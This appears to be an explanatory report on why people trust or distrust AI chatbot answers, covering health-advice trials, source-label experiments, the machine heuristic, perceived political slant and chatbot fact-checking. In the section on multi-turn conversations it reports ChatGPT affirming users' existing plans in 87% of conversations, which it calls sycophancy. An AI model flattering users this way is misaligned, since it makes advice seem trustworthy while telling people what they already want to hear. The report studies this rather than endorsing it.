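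Users' own knowledge may matter too. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial with 68 medical students. Those with an LLM chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know better than most people which symptoms to mention and which suggestions make sense, but the cases also differed from those in the Oxford trial.

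A repeat of the Oxford trial would also need a different control group. Agnoli and colleagues got an AI Overview for 96.4% of their health questions, so people who only use a search engine now usually see an AI answer first.

### Uneven performance

Even a well-measured average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI's abilities as "jagged". In early 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet struggled to count the objects in a picture. We can safely assume that a person who solves a hard equation can also count, but the same assumption can be wrong for an AI model.

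Accuracy can also vary within one subject. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports on 960 responses from OpenAI's health tool to cases written by doctors. The tool correctly classed strokes and severe allergic reactions as emergencies. But it understated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, and in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended getting checked within 24 to 48 hours.

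*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the test made the model choose a lettered option and kept it from using outside information. The paper argues that such rules change the result, though they don't always lower accuracy. In one study it discusses, letting the model answer in its own words made it slightly less accurate. The 52% is therefore a doubtful estimate for everyday use. The format is a less convincing explanation for the difference between strokes and ketoacidosis, because the model was tested the same way on both.

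This unevenness means that no single level of trust fits all of a chatbot's answers. A chatbot might be right about common medicines 98% of the time and about rare drug interactions 60% of the time. If four in five questions are about common medicines and the rest about rare interactions, it is right about 90% of the time overall. A user who is 90% sure of every answer is then slightly too doubtful about common medicines and far too confident about rare interactions. To do better, they would need to know which questions the chatbot finds hard, which people often misjudge. What they learn from one chatbot also may not apply to another. In the triage study, Grok did better than ChatGPT on vomiting and diarrhoea but much worse on coughs and sore throats.

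## Does the label "AI" raise or lower trust?

People who rank doctors above chatbots in surveys may expect a chatbot's answers to be worse, or they may mark down a good answer when they learn that a machine wrote it. The surveys don't show which. Researchers isolate the second reaction with source labels, which tell people who or what produced an answer. In the basic experiment, researchers give everyone the same text, tell a random half that a person wrote it and the other half that an AI did, and compare the ratings. Because the words are identical and the labels are assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the label.

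The label "AI" usually lowers ratings a little compared with a doctor or nurse, but it can raise them compared with an ordinary person's guess. In several experiments, the content of the text mattered at least as much as the label.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

This research began before chatbots, with statistical forecasting models. Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. Two well-known papers, each named after one of these tendencies, seem to contradict each other.

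In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people forecast how well business students had done, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own, would decide their bonus. Before choosing, different groups saw how well the model, the person, both or neither had performed.

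The model was more accurate in every study. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's on the student task and nearly twice the error on the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Those who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing a person's larger errors did not consistently reduce confidence in that person.

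Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used labels instead. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph. All of them then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true weight. Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm simply averaged earlier participants' guesses. Everyone could then revise their guess, and the researchers measured how far they moved:

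$$\text{weight on advice}=\frac{\text{final guess}-\text{first guess}}{\text{advice}-\text{first guess}}$$

People relied more on advice labeled as coming from an "algorithm" than on advice labeled as coming from "people". When estimating a weight in pounds, they moved an average of 45% of the way from their first guess toward the algorithm's advice, but 30% of the way toward advice from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second. The algorithm label also increased how far people moved toward advice about song rankings (37% against 21%) and about whether one stranger would find another attractive (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected people to rely more on advice from other people.

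The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants either preferred the model or were indifferent before they saw any results. So people may be willing to take a machine's advice at first, and turn against it when they see it fail.

Some apparent aversion to machines is a preference for one's own judgement. Logg and colleagues found that 88% of participants bet on an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, while 66% bet on it over their own. Professional experience made people less receptive to any advice. A group of 70 US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from people or an algorithm. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants, who gave that advice more weight.

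Two reviews have since pooled the results of many such studies. They report Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores (the standard deviation). If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that a random member of the higher-scoring group scores higher than a random member of the other group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the groups.

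*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI (d = 0.27) when it seemed more capable than humans and the task didn't seem to need a personal approach. Otherwise they favoured humans (d = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan, coders rated each task on both points to sort the studies. MIT Sloan gives sales forecasting as an example of a task where people favour AI. Medical advice seems to call for a personal approach, so the theory predicts that an AI label will lower trust there even if people think the AI is competent.

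Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 results from two decades of consumer research. On average, people were mildly averse to AI (d = −0.21), but the aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. It was also weaker in more realistic studies, which suggests that some of it comes from the experiments' artificial set-up.

### Labels on health advice and news

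*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) is the best-known experiment on labeling chatbot answers. Its 2,280 participants saw the same replies to questions about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the replies, and a doctor had edited and checked them. Participants read that the author was a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with AI.

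Participants rated replies labeled "AI" as less reliable and less empathetic than replies labeled "doctor", and in the second of two studies they were less willing to follow them. The effects were small (d = 0.28 for reliability in the first study), and the label didn't affect how easy people found the replies to understand. People rated replies labeled as coming from a doctor working with AI no higher than those labeled as coming from AI alone.

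Trusting the same advice less when it is labeled as AI isn't necessarily a mistake, though Reis and colleagues call it a bias. Few readers can check advice about a colonoscopy. If they have good reason to think doctors are right more often than chatbots, it makes sense to trust the same words more when a doctor wrote them. Whether readers lower their trust too much depends on how accurate doctors and chatbots are, which an experiment that uses the same text throughout can't measure.

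*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) compared the effect of the label with the effect of whether the advice sounds right. In a July 2025 experiment with a preregistered analysis plan, 1,502 US adults each read advice from a nurse, from an "AI nurse" supposedly trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT. One scenario was about lowering cholesterol and another was about chest discomfort. Half the participants read advice that most people would expect, such as seeking emergency care for chest discomfort. The other half read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating acid reflux because the details made a heart attack unlikely.

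| | Credibility of the advice (1–5) | Should the patient take it? (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| From a human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| From an "AI nurse" | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| From ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Expected advice | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Surprising advice | 3.12 | 3.12 |

Advice lost about as much credibility for being surprising (0.34 points) as for coming from an AI (0.32 to 0.40). Surprise had nearly twice as much effect as the source on people's judgments of whether the patient should take the advice. It also mattered more when the stakes were higher, lowering credibility by 0.48 points for chest discomfort and 0.20 for cholesterol. People trusted surprising advice less whether it came from the nurse or either AI. This misled them, because the surprising advice was correct. The experiment included no wrong advice, so it doesn't show how often distrusting surprising advice would have protected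 them.

The effect of the label also depended on people's attitudes to medicine. Those who were more sceptical of it, for example because they felt they understood their health better than most doctors do, tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent. The correlation was weak (0.18), and there was no such correlation for ChatGPT. Overall, participants trusted the AI nurse no more than ChatGPT, despite the nurse's supposed medical training.

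For news, the most representative evidence comes from *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025). The researchers sampled 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited at random from postal addresses. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half, it ended with a line stating that ChatGPT had generated it. The line lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. Li and Aral also found that people trusted identical search results less when they had an AI label.

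Wang and colleagues expected the penalty to grow if people first read a short explanation of generative AI, but it shrank. They ran the experiment in mid-2024 and put weekly use of ChatGPT in the UK at just 7% at the time. If familiarity weakens the effect of the label, the penalty may be smaller today.

A label that lowers trust in every answer equally can improve or worsen calibration, but it can't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. To test whether labels affect that ability, researchers have to include false statements. The Debrief, a news site, describes an experiment in which 433 people rated eight posts on subjects such as food safety and heart health, with or without a warning that they were AI-generated. The warning made accurate posts seem less credible, but it often made false ones seem more credible. One possible reason is the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that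 machines are accurate and objective, but that alone wouldn't explain why accurate posts lost credibility. With only eight posts, the result may depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose. If it holds more widely, AI labels could make readers worse at spotting misinformation.

### Separating the label from the text

In these experiments every group reads the same text, so they can show the effect of the label but not whether people like what chatbots write. A crossed design can show both, because researchers present human-written and AI-written texts under both labels.

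Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, used 65 questions that patients had posted on a public forum. Each question had one reply from a doctor on the forum and one from ChatGPT. The 1,454 participants each read one question and one reply, imagined they were the patient, and rated their trust in the reply from 1 to 5.

| | Told a doctor wrote it | Told a chatbot wrote it | Effect of the label |
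|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reply | 3.94 | 3.58 | 0.36 |
| Doctor's reply | 3.12 | 2.76 | 0.36 |
| Effect of the text | 0.82 | 0.82 | |

People trusted ChatGPT's text 0.82 points more than the doctors' text, whichever label they saw. They trusted either text 0.36 points less when they thought a chatbot had written it. The text mattered more than the label, so people still trusted ChatGPT's text 0.46 points more when both texts were labeled correctly (3.58 against 3.12).

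The preference for ChatGPT's text doesn't show that it was more accurate. Trained assistants who didn't know who had written each reply found ChatGPT's better structured, more reassuring and much less hurried than the doctors'. The doctors were writing quick replies to strangers on a forum, and doctors writing to their own patients might have done better.

How the researchers selected participants may also have affected the size of the label effect. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and kept those who passed an attention check, summarised the question correctly and remembered the stated author. This left 978 people who had read that a doctor wrote the reply, but only 476 who had read that a chatbot did. If the two groups started out the same size, the checks removed far more people from the chatbot group, and the remaining participants in each group may have differed in more than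 the label they saw.

The label mattered less for advice about relationships. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) compared 50 pieces of advice by people with 50 by GPT-4, all written for a friend facing a break-up. In the first of two experiments, 641 people rated how satisfied they would be with the advice. GPT-4's texts scored 4.02 out of 5 and the human ones 3.58. The AI label lowered scores by only about 0.17 points compared with the human label, a difference that did not meet the study's strict standard for statistical significance. The researchers had chosen texts that earlier readers thought sounded human, so the GPT-4 texts were not typical of its writing.

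Relationships are a very personal subject, so the theory in *AI aversion or appreciation?* would predict a larger penalty. Other experiments on emotional support did find one. Festor and colleagues describe a study by Rubin and colleagues in which people shared an emotional experience of their own and received a reply in a chat window. Participants found the reply less empathetic if they believed an AI had written it. They were also willing to wait significantly longer for a person's reply when they could have had an AI's immediately.

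When text has no label, readers tend to credit good writing to people. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) asked 43 Swedish mental health clinicians to rate replies to letters in a newspaper advice column without knowing whether an expert or AI wrote them. The clinicians guessed the author correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance. They rated the scientific quality of replies they attributed to an expert at 3.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.93 for those they attributed to AI.

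This gap may have arisen because clinicians marked replies down when they suspected a machine had written them, or because they suspected a machine when they thought a reply was poor. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) tested the effect of beliefs about authorship on ratings of poetry. Among readers who were told nothing about the authors, poems they took to be human scored 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale than poems they took to be AI-written. Telling other readers that the poems were by named poets instead of an AI raised scores by 0.81 points. A belief about authorship can therefore produce a gap of that size, though some readers probably also guessed the author from the poem's quality. Liking a poem is different from trusting a factual claim, but unlabelled AI text online may benefit from a similar assumption that good writing is human.

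### Live conversations and everyday use

In most label experiments, people rate a short text that answers somebody else's question. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested a situation closer to everyday use. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. A random third first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, another third discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the advisers.

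| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| How convincing the advice was | 5.01 | 3.45 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

The gap in trustworthiness was large (d = 0.92) and favoured the AI, whereas the label studies on medical advice favoured the doctor. One reason is that the human advisers were other people from the same online pool, with no special knowledge of charities. ChatGPT also wrote more, averaging 525 words per conversation against the human advisers' 65, and gave more facts and reasons. Because the two sources differed in knowledge and effort as well as label, this experiment can't show how much of the gap came from the label.

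Donations did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, since the results are compatible with ChatGPT's advice leading to donations from about £8 lower to £3 higher than a person's advice. But there is good reason to expect little difference, because both kinds of adviser recommended similar amounts. When advisers named an amount, ChatGPT suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisers £35.90. People could therefore trust one more than the other and still donate about the same.

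ChatGPT also affirmed what people already planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. A model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user is called sycophancy. An adviser who approves of an existing plan can seem trustworthy without influencing the decision. A better test of reliance would need a question with a right answer and advisers who disagree with the participant.

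Many people also doubted the label, even though Maier and colleagues promised that the study involved no deception. Everyone who talked to ChatGPT believed they were talking to an AI, but only 64% of those who talked to a person believed they were talking to a person. The main results were the same among people who believed the label, so doubt doesn't explain why the human advisers scored lower.

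Such doubts could matter more in label experiments, where they would make the label's effect look smaller than it is. Reis and Ruben checked whether participants remembered the stated author, but not whether they believed it. If 36% of Ruben's participants had disbelieved the doctor label and reacted as if they had seen the chatbot label, the measured effect of 0.36 points would be an average of no effect on them and an effect of about 0.56 on everyone else. This is only an illustration, because people may be less suspicious of a forum post than of a stranger in a chat window.

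Lower ratings don't always lead to different choices either. At the end of their second study, Reis and colleagues let people save a link to the service that had supposedly written the replies. The link was saved by 19.3% of people who thought the author was a doctor and 18.5% of those who thought it was an AI. Saving a link takes one click and shows only curiosity, so it is weak evidence of whether someone would take the medicine. In Wang's experiment, the AI label lowered the article's perceived accuracy and people's interest in the policy, but not their support for it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that messages about public policy changed views just as much with an AI label. Rubin's study is an exception, because people waited longer for a human reply, but it concerned emotional support, where people may value a human's attention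 for its own sake.

Chatbot users already know that a machine will answer, and they never see the same reply with a doctor's name on it. The useful comparison for them is between the chatbot's real answers and the answers they could get elsewhere, each correctly labeled. Ruben's and Maier's participants preferred the chatbot in that comparison, but the human replies came from a busy forum and from untrained strangers. Neither result shows how people would compare a chatbot with their own doctor or a textbook.

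Short experiments also leave out what regular users learn from experience. Participants in Dietvorst's first study lost confidence in the model after seeing 15 of its forecasts next to the actual results. Chatbot users can rarely make that comparison, so similar mistakes may not lower their trust.

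## Why do machine answers seem neutral?

People often assume that a machine doesn't take sides because a chatbot, unlike some journalists, doesn't seem to support a party or have an editor to please. This assumption is part of the machine heuristic, which also includes the belief that machines are accurate. The heuristic affects behaviour in some experiments, mostly among people who already believe in it strongly. But recent studies find little sign that readers in general see AI as less biased than journalists. When researchers ask Americans to look for political slant in chatbots' answers, both Republicans and Democrats find it.

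### The machine heuristic

S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State University, proposed the machine heuristic in 2008 as part of his MAIN model of how people judge online information. The name stands for four features of a technology: modality (such as text or video), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability. Each feature provides cues that can trigger the rules of thumb that Liao and Sundar describe. Sundar listed 29 of these rules. For example, praise from other users triggers the rule that whatever many people like is probably good.

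The machine heuristic is the inference that a source must be objective because it is a machine. Agency cues, such as an "algorithm" byline or a synthetic voice, prompt this inference by identifying the source as a machine. The idea grew out of a 2001 experiment by Sundar and Nass, which is described in Waddell's *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* (2025). People rated news stories as higher in quality when they thought a computer, rather than a human editor, had selected them, but they didn't find the computer's selection more credible. Sundar later attributed the higher quality ratings to a belief that machines are objective.

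Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested the rule more directly in *Machine Heuristic* (2019). They asked 160 people to book a flight through a chat agent, presented as either a human or a machine, which then requested their credit card details. People were more willing to give the details to the machine, especially if they already believed strongly that machines are more secure and trustworthy. That belief made no difference when the agent was presented as human. Participants only reported what they intended to do, and the experiment was about keeping a card number safe, which is different from giving a fair account of a political dispute.

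Researchers measure belief in the heuristic by asking people how far they agree with statements about machines. Sundar and Kim used five statements. In *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) developed a seven-item scale from three surveys with 1,129 participants in total. They also found six groups of words that people associate with machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Only "fair" is close to neutrality, so someone can have great faith in machines without thinking they are impartial.

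### Why a lack of motives isn't enough

In Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, Sundar suggests that people trust machines because machines don't gossip or plan to misuse a card number. Similar reasoning applies to chatbots, which don't vote or have careers to protect. This reasoning is partly sound, since self-interest and loyalty do bias people, but a source without motives can still be consistently wrong, like a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy.

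A chatbot can lean to one side because of how people built it. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, names three possible causes: the text a model learned from, the instructions it received in later training, and the policies the company added. A business that builds a chatbot into its own product can usually add further instructions, which users don't see. The people who write these instructions have interests, and some could slant the answers on purpose.

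Hall also compares chatbots with newspapers. In 1870, almost 90% of the urban American dailies that covered politics advertised their connection to a party. Readers of a Republican paper could allow for its Republican views. Chatbot users can't easily see what assumptions lie behind an answer, so they don't know what to allow for.

### Do people see AI as less biased than journalists?

Earlier experiments gave some support to the machine heuristic. In one study cited by Waddell, people reading news about abortion perceived less hostile bias when they thought a machine had written it. Waddell tested the idea with 820 US adults in July 2023. They read a story about the weather or the stock market, and the byline named either a human reporter or an "algorithm reporter". Half the stories also included a contentious claim, for example that President Biden's policies had caused the market's gains.

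In Waddell's study, readers rated stories with an algorithm's byline 3.11 out of 7 for bias and stories with a human's byline 3.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They trusted the algorithm's stories slightly less (4.69 against 4.96), but only if they had been told beforehand who wrote the story. Of the readers who weren't told, only about half could recall the author afterwards. Some earlier studies may have found no effect because readers didn't notice the byline. Whether a story contained contentious claims didn't change the byline's effect on credibility.

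Waddell also asked participants whether a news story written by an algorithm "must be objective" and "must be free of bias". Agreement averaged 2.89 on a scale from 1 to 7, so most people probably disagreed. But "must" is a strong word, and someone could reject it and still think algorithms are usually fairer than reporters.

Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a short factual post from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Overall, the source had no significant effect on perceived bias, objectivity, accuracy or credibility. The researchers found a difference only among people who strongly endorsed the machine heuristic, in an analysis they added after seeing the data. People who endorsed the heuristic also tended to rate the posts better whether the source was human or AI, so the heuristic scale may partly measure a general readiness to trust what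 one reads.

People who strongly trust machines can also be harder to please. Oh and Park (2022), in *Are You Aware of What You Are Watching?*, gave 89 South Koreans the same list of 14 videos and told them that either an expert editor or an AI had chosen it. Half the videos broke YouTube's rules, with content such as hate speech and fake news. People rated the recommendations more highly when they thought an AI had made them (4.18 out of 7 against 3.62). But among people with the most trust in machines, those who saw the list most clearly as a machine's work liked it least. Oh and Park suggest that these people expected the AI to know their tastes, which the fixed list ignored. The sample was small, and the three questions about trust in machines didn't measure one attitude very consistently.

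### Distrust of people

Some people may turn to AI because they distrust the alternatives. Molina and Sundar asked 676 Americans to judge a system that flagged hate speech and posts about suicide, according to Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*. Participants read that the system's decisions were made by an AI, a person or both. Those who trusted other people less tended to trust the AI's decisions more, as did conservatives. The researchers suggest this may be because conservatives distrust the mainstream media and social media companies. Experienced technology users trusted the AI less because they doubted that it could understand the nuances of language.

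*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) looked for the same pattern in advice-seeking. The study asked 55 Colombian students whom they would turn to in 30 situations: an AI such as ChatGPT, a voice assistant, a friend their own age, an adult or a priest. The students chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28%. In nine of the situations, mostly factual ones, they chose AI 74% of the time. Students who had less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose AI.

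The study doesn't fully support its title. The students had to choose an adviser, so those who distrusted the human ones had few options except machines. The researchers' statistical models were little better than chance at separating students who chose AI from those who didn't, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.63 in the three situations they analysed. As a group, the students said they trusted adults more than AI.

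Distrust of people can be a good reason to trust AI more than those people, but it is weak evidence that AI is right, because a source doesn't become more accurate when people stop trusting the alternatives.

### The political slant that users perceive

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall measured how Americans judge chatbots' political answers. They put 30 contentious questions on subjects such as school vouchers and transgender rights to 24 LLMs from eight companies. 10,007 Americans then compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which model had written which, and made 180,126 judgements (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

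Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats saw one too, even though partisans usually find views close to their own more neutral than their opponents do. People rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with about four times the perceived slant of Google's. Elon Musk's company xAI came second, despite its public commitment to unbiased answers. In a repeat with the main models available in late summer 2025, people rated xAI's chatbot, Grok, as the most left-leaning. Newer models have since replaced these, so the ranking may have changed.

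One question was whether the US should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness", and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. People saw this answer as left-leaning. A Google model set out strong arguments on both sides and noted that the states disagree, and people saw its answer as neutral.

The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance". People found these answers less biased and better in quality, and were more likely to trust them. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. In the later survey, people rated answers that favoured their own side above those that favoured the other, but Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted.

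These results show that people don't always assume machines are neutral, but not how often users notice slant unprompted. The researchers asked about slant directly and put two answers side by side, whereas a chatbot user normally sees one answer and is thinking about something else. Perceived slant also depends on where readers place the political centre. Hall argues that there is no better standard for questions about values, because such questions have no correct answer to measure slant against.

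AI companies have published their own tests of political bias, which use their models as judges. Hall, a paid adviser to Meta, objects that a biased model may not detect its own bias, and reports that models' ratings often differ from the public's. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues found a related problem in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) when they asked models to classify news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content and 2.0% of far-right content.

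### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Such errors matter because many people who use chatbots for news also ask them how reliable other sources are. On the social network X, users can tag Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity, an AI search service, between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots on X. Grok's replies appear publicly in the thread (*Asking Grok*, 2026), so everyone who reads the thread can see the answer to one person's question.

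*Fact-check?* (2026) notes that requests to the chatbot are almost always worded as a bare "is this true?". The chatbot has to work out from the post whether the user is asking if an event happened, if a picture is genuine or if somebody said the quoted words.

Renault and colleagues found that Grok's ratings agreed with those of professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The professionals agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, about 6 to 10 percentage points more, so a bot that disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through the developer interface agreed with fact-checkers more often than the Grok bot on X did. Users therefore can't assume that a model that does well in tests will do equally well inside an app.

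Breaking news is especially hard to fact-check because reliable reports may not exist yet. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok's answers during the conflict, when recycled footage and AI-generated videos of strikes were widespread. Chopra (2025) reports in *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory replies.

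In Renault's study, fact-checks from LLMs improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other research. But wrong verdicts can also persuade people. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), an experiment with an early chatbot, found that people believed true headlines less after the AI had wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when the AI was unsure about them. Fact-checks written by people made participants better at telling true headlines from false ones.

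People don't seem to see machines as simply neutral, because their reactions can depend on which machine gave the verdict. When Renault and colleagues revealed the name of the bot, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks but not to Perplexity's. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. That same year, Americans who didn't know which model they were reading rated Grok's political answers as the most left-leaning. The contrast suggests many people choose a chatbot by what they think of its owner, much as they might choose a newspaper, although asking for a fact-check and asking for a view on the death penalty are different tasks.

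### Tone, balance and accuracy

When people call an answer neutral, they may mean that its tone is calm and free of loaded words, that it presents each side of a dispute fairly, or that it reports the facts accurately, whichever side they help.

Hall gives an example from February 2024, when a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini answered that both were bad and that each person must decide. The answer was even in tone and balanced, but badly wrong. An accurate answer would have said unequivocally that Hitler did more harm. Google quickly fixed this particular fault.

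Hall argues that a chatbot should present the competing views when a question depends on values or the evidence is mixed, and give a plain answer when the evidence is overwhelming. Deciding which kind of question has been asked is often the hardest part. Whether a warmer year is evidence of climate change, for example, is a scientific question, but many readers will see it as a political one.

This limits what we can learn from the experiment with neutral instructions. It mostly used questions about values, where a balanced answer leaves out no correct conclusion. On a question that science has settled, the same instruction could make an answer both vaguer and more trusted. Hall also suspects that readers may take a plain statement of fact as a sign of bias. Anyone who uses balance as a test of reliability would then trust evasive answers too much and correct ones too little.

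## Can people tell when an AI answer is wrong?

When people read an AI answer on a subject they don't know well, without checking it, they can tell whether it is right only slightly better than by guessing. In three experiments, people rated a more accurate answer above a less accurate one roughly 55–60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They do much better when they have something to compare the answer with.

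Experience can teach them only about the errors they discover.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Steyvers and colleagues measured LLMs' confidence in their answers and people's confidence in those answers after reading them. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now outdated.

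When an LLM answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each letter it could write. The researchers took the probabilities of A, B, C and D, rescaled them to add up to 100%, and used the chosen letter's probability as the model's confidence. Trivia questions have no fixed options, so the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

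The 301 participants, all in the US, did not see these probabilities. Each read 40 questions with the LLM's explanations of its answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. To illustrate the gap, the paper gives a question where the model's confidence is 46% and the reader's is 95%.

In the table, a lower calibration error is better. A discrimination score (AUC) of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

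| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | |
| Model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| People, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **Discrimination** | | | |
| Model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| People, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

When people read ordinary explanations, their calibration error on the multiple-choice questions was about twice the models' or more, mainly because people were overconfident. On trivia questions, people's error was close to the models'. For all three models, the model's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people's confidence did (the discrimination gap), so the explanations conveyed little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful.

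Participants who thought they knew a subject were not clearly better at judging answers about it. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the LLM's, and the two matched 82% of the time. When the answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the LLM was right 39% of the time.

The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model supposedly was. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. Both scores are low partly because the researchers had assigned phrases such as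 "I am sure" and "I am not sure" regardless of the model's real confidence.

To estimate what would happen if the wording did match the model's confidence, the researchers used only the ratings where it already did, for example where "I am not sure" went with a low probability. In these ratings, people's calibration and discrimination were both better, as the table shows. No participant used a chatbot that worked this way. The researchers also picked the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results, which inflates the scores. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the discrimination score for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 instead of 0.69, still above the 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

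Matched wording did not help participants answer more questions correctly themselves. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one.

Reading an LLM's answer can also make people more overconfident. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), which had 1,364 participants, seeing an LLM's answer raised people's accuracy from 63% to 69% and their confidence in their own answers from 67% to 78%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 4 percentage points to 9.

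### How much depends on hard questions

The models in Steyvers's study were right on only 50–63% of the questions, partly because the researchers chose questions from across the whole range of model confidence. This selection makes people look more overconfident than they would be in ordinary use. The effect is largest for trivia, where GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen questions right but 85% of the larger sample they came from. Someone who gave every answer a 75% chance of being right would be 12 points overconfident on the chosen questions and 10 points underconfident on the larger sample. The selection hardly mattered for PaLM 2, which got only 51% of the full set right.

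As with people, how well LLMs' confidence matches their accuracy depends on the difficulty of the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that LLMs are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest.

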